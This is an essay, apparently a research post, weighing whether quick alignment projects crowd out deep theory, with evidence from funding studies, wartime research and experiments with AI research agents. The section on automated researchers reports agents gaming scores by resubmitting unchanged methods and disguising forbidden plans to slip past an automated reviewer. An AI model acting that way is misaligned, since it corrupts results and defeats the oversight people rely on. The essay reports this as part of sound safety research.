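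### What quick work would have to take

Joining a fellowship in the spring takes the graduate away from deep work only if she would otherwise have done some, and could have done it well. If she would otherwise have worked at a bank, the fellowship displaces no deep work and might bring her closer to it, since some fellows work with theorists. She could also be drawn away later, if she enjoys the fellowship, stays for the extension, accepts an offer from an AI company and never sends off her doctoral applications. Drawing people away can be the main way quick projects displace deep work only if many fellows had a serious option of doing deep work instead.

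Deep work can lose mentors' time more easily, because an hour a mentor spends with a fellow can't go to anyone else. Short stays also require more explaining. Suppose a senior theorist needs 30 hours to bring a newcomer up to date on his problem. Over five years, one doctoral student would take 30 hours of his time, while three new fellows a year would take 450. This displaces deep work only if the mentor would otherwise have done such work or trained someone else to do it, and not if he would have run another quick experiment with a language model.

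Funding quick projects displaces deep work when a funder turns down a strong five-year plan to pay for several fellowships, but not when the funder receives no such plans. Short grants can also discourage deep work, even if the funder is generous, because a theorist who has to reapply every year has a reason to pick questions that will produce results by the next application.

Prestige could have a similar effect if employers count recent papers and newcomers choose their problems with that in mind. A year of experiments would probably give the graduate more to put on her CV than a year of failed attempts at a definition.

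Finally, the theorist might keep his salary and students but lose his readers. If his colleagues have five hours a week for reading and the number of papers about current models doubles, his sixty-page argument about agency competes with twice as many of those papers for their time. That is a loss if somebody would otherwise have read and used it.

### Wentworth's two explanations

The best-known claim that easy work has taken over the field comes from John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes it as given that most of the field is doing this, refers doubters to other essays, and asks how it could have happened.

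Wentworth's main answer is selection. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, enter a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to matter for human survival, but Bob's output is much easier to measure than that kind of progress.

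This effect can be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that each person working on a hard problem has a 3% chance per month of getting a first real result, while each person on an easy problem has a 40% chance. After three months, about 9% of the people on hard problems have something to show, compared with 78% of those on easy ones. If equal numbers start on each and only people with results stay, about one in ten of those who remain work on hard problems. This would happen even if nobody were lazy or mistaken, and even if the hard problems were worth a hundred times as much. As Wentworth points out, it would also happen if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

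In this story, Alice would have given up even if Bob had never applied, so selection alone isn't crowding out. It becomes crowding out when Bob and others like him become the mentors and grant reviewers for the next cohort and prefer work that resembles their own.

Wentworth thinks the AI companies are a special case of selection. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI, needs a safety strategy, and consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, while the other's views can be loosely interpreted to allow racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that favors racing even more than the original.

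Wentworth's second explanation is psychological. Carol also studies eliciting latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases, nobody could detect the problem, so nobody could learn from failures or train the AI to avoid them. She briefly wonders whether there is a solution that doesn't rely on accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to start and within seconds turns back to something easier. She may justify this by adding an assumption that makes the problem tractable, or by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which can solve the harder problem later. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

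That account is harder to test. Wentworth says that someone who turns away from a hard problem will always find a rationalisation, and another if the first one fails. But a researcher with good reasons for working on something easier would also give reasons, and more of them if pressed. Carol's hope that near-term AI will finish the job is close to Nesov's argument for handing over an agenda, and her motives for believing it don't affect whether it is true.

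Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can see how to start on the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral researcher in physics, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He blames student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for recruiting ordinary science undergraduates instead. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study. He also thinks physicists who move into alignment should form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they encourage each other to work on the core problems.

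If he is right about the ability required, his argument is weaker support for crowding out than it first appears. The core problems lose no useful researchers when graduates who couldn't make progress on them choose easier ones. The harm would have to come from quick projects drawing away money, prestige or attention, or the few newcomers who could have succeeded at the core problems.

### Replies to Wentworth

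An organiser of ILIAD, an alignment theory conference that Wentworth had praised as an exception, was among the first to object. The organiser considered mathematical research neglected and possibly crucial, but thought Wentworth's dismissal of everything else was unfair and uninformed. In the organiser's view, sparse autoencoders were exciting, research on debate was vitally important, and alarming demonstrations of AI misbehaviour had probably influenced policy more than any long conceptual essay. The organiser also worried that such attacks would antagonise people and make theory harder to defend. Another reader complained that critics of experimental work kept repeating the same general objection, often apparently without reading the papers, instead of explaining where a particular project would fail. In this reader's experience, researchers were often willing to change direction after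 a conversation about such specific problems.

Leo Gao, who also defends ambitious interpretability, thought Wentworth was comparing the field with an unreachable ideal. He drew an analogy with research on making AI more capable, where some linguists and computer scientists used to insist that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so were no progress towards real intelligence. They were partly right about the networks' limits, but wrong that this meant no progress. Gao guessed that at least 90% of the papers at a typical NeurIPS conference are useless for building AGI, partly because of bad incentives. Capabilities research has still moved alarmingly fast, so a large amount of bad work doesn't show that good work is missing.

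Wentworth replied that even the most successful and imitated work in alignment was bad, and that this was his complaint, rather than the volume of bad work. Gao answered that in AI research the important papers had often been unpopular at first. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed the paper that showed how predictably language models improve with size. This is a good answer to the claim that a field can't progress while its most popular work is bad, but Gao's examples come from a field with thousands of researchers and, at the time, no deadline. Alignment has 600 researchers, so there are fewer chances for an unfashionable group to get it right.

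Wentworth agreed with Gao that interpretability might work, since its culture seemed healthier to him, although he thought 90% of it was also bad. But he called four other lines of research that Gao defended basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people. These included debate and deliberately creating misaligned models to study. People who do this work would deny that it is useless, and the exchange didn't settle the question.

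Another reply accepts much of the pattern but attributes it to employers' incentives. The commenter guessed that the main cause was the kind of work AI companies do. Their safety research needs a lot of engineering, so they hire good engineers, who can make immediate progress on an assigned problem without spending long on whether it is the right one. The commenter had also met extremely capable people who hadn't thought much about what making superintelligence safe would take, and considered this a far more common failing than avoiding hard problems. On this account, recruiting physicists wouldn't help much, because they would face the same job market, but funding more jobs in which people choose their own hard problems might help.

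This seems more plausible than a widespread failure of nerve, because it doesn't require knowing what hundreds of people are avoiding. It also fits Wentworth's own story about the chief executive. But a company that wants results within months will hire Bob, so an employer's incentives and selection by early results can easily reinforce each other.

Later reviewers were divided. One thought that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is people correctly choosing problems they can solve, and said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Most of the early alumni who answered the programme's survey had a graduate degree, though Wentworth doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning compares with one in physics. Another reviewer found the argument insightful, especially on recruitment, but disagreed with its premise that alignment is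 a single problem to attack head-on, arguing that people with good enough taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity.

Some theorists are also less sure than Wentworth that the neglected work would help. One early contributor to agent foundations, who worked out the main result behind a paper on cooperation between computer programs, said recently that the subject is "only" an extremely fun field, without much connection to the alignment of AI now in development. If he is right, quick projects may have displaced less of value than one would expect from the number of missing theorists.

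### What a deadline adds

Selection by early results would work the same way even if transformative AI were fifty years off. Alice would still have nothing to show after three months, and Bob would still get the next grant. So the pattern Wentworth describes, if it exists, isn't evidence that short timelines have distorted the field.

A near deadline could worsen this displacement by making people less patient. In the made-up example, 10% of the people who pass a three-month review work on hard problems. If funders waited three years, 67% of the people on hard problems and nearly everyone on easy ones would have a result, so hard problems would account for 40% of those who pass. But a funder who expects transformative AI in 2029 can't reasonably wait until 2030 to judge Alice's work.

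The deadline also leaves the field less time to correct a mistake. With decades to go, researchers may take up a neglected problem once the easy ones run out, and Alice may return to it with better tools. Even Wentworth said that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be. Part of his complaint is therefore about speed, and a field with fifty years left could address that part by continuing its current work.

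But a deadline can also make quick work the right choice. On the graduate's forecast, a five-year project would probably finish too late. A theorist who drops the project for that reason has weighed its value and its chances, which may not be true of one who drops it because a review panel wanted results in March. In either case, an observer sees a theorist who has started running experiments, and would have to ask whether the theorist would have made the same move with a longer grant.

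### Long grants for biologists

The economics paper *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied the effect of longer grants in biology. It compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI supports a person for five years at a time, allows a lot of freedom and tolerates early failure. NIH grants fund a specific project, and a scientist whose project disappoints may well lose the next grant.

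HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mostly show the effect of that selection. The economists instead drew their comparison group from biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, gave more weight to those who most resembled HHMI's choices, and looked at how each group's output changed after the appointment. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. About 35% more of the HHMI scientists' papers were also cited less than the least-cited work they had published before their appointment, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

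This is the best evidence that long, patient funding changes what researchers attempt, and it supports giving the senior theorist five years without annual reviews. It is much weaker evidence about the graduate, because everyone in the study already had an impressive record. HHMI investigators also had more money, and no statistical adjustment can completely rule out that the foundation chose them for qualities the economists couldn't observe.

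The comparison doesn't include anything as short as an alignment fellowship either. An NIH grant commonly lasts three to five years, about as long as a doctorate. If moving from one long grant to a longer and more forgiving one has this much effect, a three-month project might restrict researchers much more, but nobody has measured that. The benefits also took years to appear. An appointment that begins in 2027 would end in 2032, so if the graduate's forecast is right, most of the extra breakthroughs would arrive too late.

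### Racing and the quality of research

Working fast can also lower the quality of the quick work itself. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in *Race to the Bottom* using the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. The archive is unusually well suited to this because each structure comes with objective measures of how well the researchers did the work, such as how detailed the data are. Hill and Stein predicted each structure's potential from facts known at the start of the project, including how many papers had already been written about the protein. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

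High-potential structures, the ones biologists cared about most, were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race between teams. Researchers finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Quality might also fall with a protein's potential because important proteins are harder to work with. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at structural genomics groups, whose federally funded scientists aim to cover many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with over 80% of other researchers' structures. Quality fell less steeply with potential in these groups, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a separate survey experiment across several sciences, researchers said they would work faster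 and run fewer checks when told that a project was very competitive.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment, though it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. At $120,000 for a typical structure, the economists estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

Alignment has races too, and the refusal paper led to a dispute over priority. If the most promising questions attract the most fellows, they may also get the most hurried answers. But a shared deadline differs from a race, because a biologist who publishes first mainly takes credit from a rival, while an alignment result that arrives before 2029 may be worth more to everyone than a better one that arrives later. Some loss of quality could then be justified. However, biologists had decades to replace poor structures, and there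 might be no time to correct a hasty alignment result from 2029.

Researchers might also rush less if they knew the penalty for losing a race. In a related study of protein structures, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that papers beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals, but still kept most of their citations. A funder who wants careful work on popular questions could copy the structural genomics groups and pay some people to be thorough, regardless of who publishes first.

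### Crowded fields and new ideas

The strongest evidence for the argument about attention comes from citations. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Chu and Evans expected a large volume of new papers to protect famous work from competition, because overloaded readers fall back on what they already know and authors learn to present their ideas as additions to familiar papers. New ideas also compete with one another. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile so quickly that many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads across the whole pile.

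The data are consistent with this. In subjects with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the fifty most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. In subjects with 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. As a subject grows, its new papers also become less likely to disrupt earlier work. A paper is disruptive, roughly, if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on.

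The percentages come from the study, and multiplying them by the number of papers gives the counts:

| Papers per year in the field | Disruptive papers | Very disruptive papers (top 5% on the measure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49%, or 490 | 8.8%, or 88 |
| 10,000 | 27%, or 2,700 | 3.6%, or 360 |
| 100,000 | 13%, or 13,000 | 0.6%, or 600 |

The shares fall steeply, but the counts keep rising. A hundred times as many papers come with about seven times as many very disruptive ones. So on these figures, growth makes new ideas harder to find and much more expensive, but doesn't reduce their number. (The counts compare fields of different sizes, so they don't predict what would happen to any one field as it grew.)

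Alignment is probably near the top row. If its 604 technical researchers each wrote two papers a year, the total would be about 1,200. By that measure, the field could grow a good deal before it resembled the largest fields in the study. However, alignment researchers also read the enormous machine learning literature, so a theorist's essay has to compete with those papers for their attention.

Chu and Evans can't rule out other causes. In their supplement, they discuss the possibility that small, young fields try many directions until they find a productive one, then both grow and settle down. They do find that size has an effect beyond that of time. But this explanation fits alignment fairly well, since language model research has only recently given the field shared methods. If researchers have converged because the methods work, fewer new directions would be a good sign. Wentworth would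 say they have converged on the problems that are easy to work on rather than the ones that matter.

### Research in the Second World War

The Second World War is an obvious case of urgent work displacing deep work on purpose. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 research contracts. The OSRD worked on radar, rockets, penicillin and malaria, and on nuclear fission until the army took that over.

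By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research involved 78% of the top American physicists and 52% of the top chemists. It mostly funded applied research, development and testing. James Conant, one of its leaders, said that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that during a crisis scientists had to use what they already knew.

The scientists on the wartime projects started with a great deal of knowledge. Physicists had discovered fission in 1938, and British scientists brought the cavity magnetron, the key component of the new radar, to the United States in the autumn of 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran OSRD, later argued for more government support for basic research in peacetime, partly because the wartime projects had depended on it.

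The comparison supports sprints only if alignment is in a similar position, with most of the necessary knowledge already available. Soares would deny that it is, since he thinks nobody yet knows what a solution would look like, while people who expect today's methods to scale would largely agree that it is. The war doesn't settle that disagreement, but it does suggest that a field can stop deep work for a few years without disaster if it has unused ideas to draw on and can return to deep work afterwards. If the graduate's forecast is right, alignment researchers may not get the chance to return to it.

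OSRD also worked less hastily than its urgency might suggest. When a problem was very uncertain, it funded several rival approaches at once. Its contracts often ran for only about six months, but researchers informally understood that they could expect an extension if the work was going well, and OSRD let them decide how to do it. An alignment funder could do the same, using short contracts to support long projects, provided that it counted Alice's definition of progress as well as Bob's. The intense wartime work also seems to have trained a generation of researchers and research managers.

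But much of the history comes from participants who had their own policies to promote, and Gross and Sampat warn against applying it too freely to other problems. OSRD had almost unlimited money and a director with direct access to the president. It could also draw on a whole country's physicists, who had spent years in basic research. Alignment has no comparable reserve of trained researchers, except perhaps the physicists Wentworth would like to recruit.

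### What has happened to deep work in alignment

Direct evidence from alignment is thin and mixed. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations work, which had ten full-time staff, as closed in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed with about ten technical staff, closed the same year. Meanwhile the field as a whole was growing faster than expected. An older version of the analysis's model had predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025, a fifth fewer than the analysis found. The biggest categories were language model safety, interpretability and a mixed group of mostly experimental work.

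Neither closure is a clear case of crowding out, though. The Oxford institute closed after years of administrative trouble with its university. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute still exists, but its leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned to policy and public communication. Short timelines contributed to that decision directly, rather than through sprints taking the institute's people or money.

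Other groups have started or grown. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), the head of a small agent foundations group announced that it was now called Dovetail Research. The group uses formal mathematics to clarify the problems and doesn't claim to solve most of them. ARC was recruiting in 2026 after Christiano's return. The critical reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought the field was growing every year, "including many agent foundations approaches". If the reviewer is right, theory's share of the field may have shrunk while the number of theorists held steady or rose. Nobody seems to have counted these groups' staff year by year.

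The funding is no easier to trace. Open Philanthropy (2025), the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published a list of 21 areas of technical safety research it wanted to fund. It starred its favourites, put a dagger next to topics that would have to meet a high bar, and encouraged applicants to avoid the daggers and ideally choose a star. One of the starred topics was jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment, which researchers can study on current models. A list from such a large funder probably steers applicants, but it doesn't show how much money each area received or how many good long-term proposals the funder turned down.

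Yearly surveys of the field could show which lines of research have appeared or died out. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the third in its series, organises about 800 links, but its authors aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. The reviews list research agendas, so comparing editions wouldn't show whether the people working on an agenda that died out had moved to quick projects or left alignment.

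Fellowship programmes could test whether they draw people away from deep work. MATS, for example, could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, looking separately at those who had also been considering a doctorate or a post in theory. If the rejected applicants were doing more deep work three years later, the fellowship would have drawn people away from it. If most had taken ordinary software jobs, the fellowship would mainly have drawn people from those jobs instead. A funder could check its grants in a similar way by asking outside experts to review the multi-year proposals it rejected alongside the short ones it accepted, without telling them which it had funded.

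## How AI research assistants change the balance

Quick work can displace deep work only if both need the same people's time. AI research assistants are changing how much human time each kind of work takes. They already save a lot of time on some research tasks and very little on others. This affects which skills are worth years of the graduate's training.

### Four kinds of research work

In his March 2026 note, Africa, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, named five factors that decide how soon AI can take over a research task: how easily people can check the output, how well specified the task is, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the task combines. These factors tend to be correlated, so he sorted research into four groups.

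| Kind of work | Example in alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a set of benchmarks on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months for most tasks; mathematics perhaps 6–12 months later |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for sycophancy | AI could handle experimental tasks of about a week by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
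| Turning vague concerns into precise questions | Defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to test for it | AI perhaps doubles people's speed, with no bigger change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding whether a line of research is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go; AI helps a little |

Research contributors mostly carry out tasks that are already specified. The graduate's two-week project, in which she runs a public sycophancy test on five models, is this kind of work. The senior theorist, by contrast, is turning a vague concern into a precise question when he tries to define the dangerous behaviour he wants to limit.

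When execution takes little effort, someone who picks good questions can get many more of them answered, which is why Africa wanted funders to back good taste over execution. He also wanted them to pay for open-ended technical work and research tools. He suggested hiring large numbers of people with good taste, but had little confidence in that idea.

He mentioned some developments that could upset his forecast. Somebody might find a quick way to test claims about alignment, which would make vague questions much easier for AI to work on. A machine might also be able to find by searching what people find by intuition, which would make taste less special than it looks.

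### How the forecast has held up

His evidence that mathematics would lag is already out of date. In March the best model solved 37.5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that each take about a week. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, corrected many of the problems in June, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Some right answers may have been marked wrong in March, which could explain part of the rise.

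Africa had told funders of theoretical work to expect human researchers to stay essential there for longer than in experimental machine learning. That assumption no longer looks safe for proofs and calculations that someone has already specified. But FrontierMath problems have definite answers, so scores on them are weak evidence of whether AI can choose the right definition.

Africa seems to have expected too much too soon on execution. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system still needs a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks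 that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

A November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often OpenAI's agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 35% of requests to launch one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the update, gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which developers train and test models. Of these tasks, that is probably the closest to alignment work.

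Africa's middle projection was that by October AI would succeed half the time on tasks that take about two days. He extrapolated it from METR's benchmark, where tasks have a clear standard of success, whereas OpenAI's figures come from whatever its staff asked for. The mix of requests also changes as agents improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't reflect only better models. Even so, a company whose agents fail more than half the time on an afternoon's work is not close to having automated execution. Africa's longer deadline for that is March 2027.

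### Alignment failures that have a score

AI has done best at alignment research where it can measure its success against a benchmark. The most thorough test is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), where AI agents had to train each of the ten failures mentioned earlier, such as deception, out of a small language model.

Five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results with one another and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

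A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, closes half the gap to a perfect result. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left even one of them unimproved scored zero. They also hid one benchmark from the agents. On all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on that benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

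For comparison, the team recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to come up with a method, and they proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the researchers never got to run their ideas and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The researchers would probably have fixed some of those three if they had been able to run even one experiment. The result therefore shows the value of making many attempts more clearly than it shows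 any difference in the quality of ideas.

But the attempts are cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents working for 48 hours cost roughly $960, plus the cost of computing for training. The researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight-hour attempt at one idea.

The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This is some evidence against the view that people will supply the direction and AI the labour, at least when a failure already has good benchmarks. However, the researchers who supplied the ideas averaged only half the five years of experience that Gleave thinks it takes to become a research lead, and the team acknowledges that stronger researchers might have done better.

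Human work still contributed in other ways. People chose the failures and validated the benchmarks. Training against a single benchmark produced improvements that didn't generalise, so it mattered that somebody had assembled several different ones. Without the survey of earlier research, agents working on sycophancy closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though that comes from a single run. One of the agents' methods against jailbreaks was to edit the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found during a short fellowship.

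Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to get a forbidden plan past the automated reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

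### Research questions without a score

The same model did much worse when nobody gave it a number to improve, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In this experiment, mentioned earlier, an agent worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when incoming data has changed in ways that make a model for tabular data unreliable. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

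Both rejected it. On a six-point scale, the paper on personas got 2 and the one on changing data got 1. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering ability, but most had also expected the papers to fail for lack of creativity and judgment.

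The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the ones the authors had first tried, but rejected them after tests on data that were too small or hand-picked to settle anything. They began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so rejecting ideas this readily left them with their weakest one. In the personas project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budget left.

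The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were poor. They sent drafts to a second copy of the model for review, and it never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that human experts later found. But it listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have changed the experiment. An experienced supervisor might have told them on the second day to start again.

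Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. One grader, Africa, had already predicted that AI would lack this kind of judgment, but the other gave a lower score and reported similar faults. The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the authors. One, about emergent misalignment, was that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

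The two experiments suggest that the task mattered more than the model. Both gave Opus 4.8 days to work, but Chen's agents could abandon a bad idea as soon as its score came back, while those of Kirgis and colleagues had to recognise bad ideas for themselves. Companies have since released several newer models, which may do better.

### Why conceptual work is harder to check

The rejected papers were visibly bad. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, treats unnoticed mistakes as the greater danger. It defines fuzzy tasks as those without clear criteria for success. Some are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because an AI trained to satisfy those people will learn to repeat their mistakes.

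One such task is deciding what a test of a model shows about its real motives. Developers can't release a powerful system to see whether it does something terrible, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Even if an AI runs these tests perfectly, someone still has to judge how strongly a good result supports the conclusion that the powerful system would behave well.

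Researchers also have to judge what results show when put together. Ten studies that find a model safe are much weaker evidence if they share an assumption, just as ten research agendas offer less protection if they all fail together. Copies of one AI system share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so ten of their papers may provide little more evidence than one.

According to Africa's note, Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks people could verify the case for a system's safety reasonably well by drawing on independent lines of evidence. His essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats conceptual work as the hardest part to evaluate, because neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it. If Bowkis and his colleagues are right, independent evidence will also be scarce once the same AI has produced most of the evidence.

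Human researchers make systematic mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an ether carried light, and it took experiments and a new theory to change their minds. Bowkis and his colleagues argue that AI mistakes will be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. AI systems also make unfamiliar errors. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Physicists had decades to discover their mistake, but a mistaken verdict on a powerful AI could lead a company to release it.

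The paper gives reasons to expect such errors but doesn't measure how many get past reviewers, and it says that many current ones are fairly easy to catch. It suggests ways to find out more, such as using projects that people finished too recently for the AI to have learned about them in training. Kirgis and colleagues did something close to this, and experts on the exact question needed days to review each paper.

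The time experts need to review papers could become a serious limit. An expert who needs two days per review can get through about a hundred papers a year if she does nothing else. A hundred agents with a few thousand dollars each could produce that many in a week. Reviewers could save time by letting AI pick out the important papers, but then they would depend on its judgment of importance.

Training AI to do this work well is difficult for the same reason. Developers could train it on a related task with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over to designing new ones. But they can't tell whether it has unless someone can reliably judge the new tests. They could also break a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer, although some of these will still require judgment.

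### Whether assistants help novices learn

Newcomers have usually started by carrying out experiments that someone else has specified, partly because they can do this work and partly because it teaches them what a faulty experiment looks like. If AI agents take over that work, newcomers may not get the practice. The agents might also save them months of routine work, leaving more time for questions that nobody has answered.

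Recent studies of programming students give some support to the first worry. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used AI with 26 who didn't. The AI group averaged 0.89 out of 1 on the coding tasks, and the others averaged 0.69. Straight afterwards, though, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Recalling a line is a crude measure of understanding, and on one task the AI group had spent only about half as long with the code.

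*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which compared coding agents with ordinary chatbots, comes closer to the graduate's situation. Its participants were 59 computer science students, 42 of them on master's or doctoral courses. Students with agents produced more, but they understood less of their code and found it harder to extend. Research depends heavily on extending earlier work, because a first result nearly always leads to a second experiment.

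*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), however, reports an older experiment in which beginners who had used OpenAI's Codex did no worse when they later worked without it. They were learning the basics with a much less capable tool, so the result may not apply to students who delegate whole projects.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and looked for signs of AI help in their practice, such as getting more problems right at the first attempt. Some users probably had AI do their practice for them, while others used it to practise better. Among newer users who reached a major student contest that bans AI, those whose habits had shifted more towards the pattern associated with AI help tended to perform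 better. This doesn't show that AI improved them, since people who had let it do their practice would seldom have qualified.

Yao's point also matters to supervisors and fellowship directors. Two applicants can submit equally good projects even if only one understands the work, and *(Im)Paired Programming* found that agents hide differences in students' skill. A selection test without AI, or a long conversation about why an experiment went wrong, would reveal more about an applicant's understanding than the finished paper.

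None of these studies measured research taste, which agents could help people develop by speeding up their experiments. Someone who finishes a project every month instead of every six months sees ten results in ten months rather than five years. She would learn little from them if she let the agent choose each project and explain each failure. Agents also can't shorten the years it may take to find out whether other researchers found a result useful.

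Chen's project shows how far a newcomer can now reach. Its first author was in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents tried far more training methods than one person could have tested during a fellowship. This took good engineering and presumably good supervision, and he had a company's resources. OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. At that rate, the $12,000 computing budget of a MATS fellow would last five days. (It would also pay for 3,000 hours of one of Chen's agents, so careful choice of tasks makes a big difference.)

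Novices may also lose contact with experienced colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding office hours. This removed a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but beginners may now have fewer chances to hear from a colleague that an experiment isn't worth running.

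### Cheap labour, costly judgment and timing

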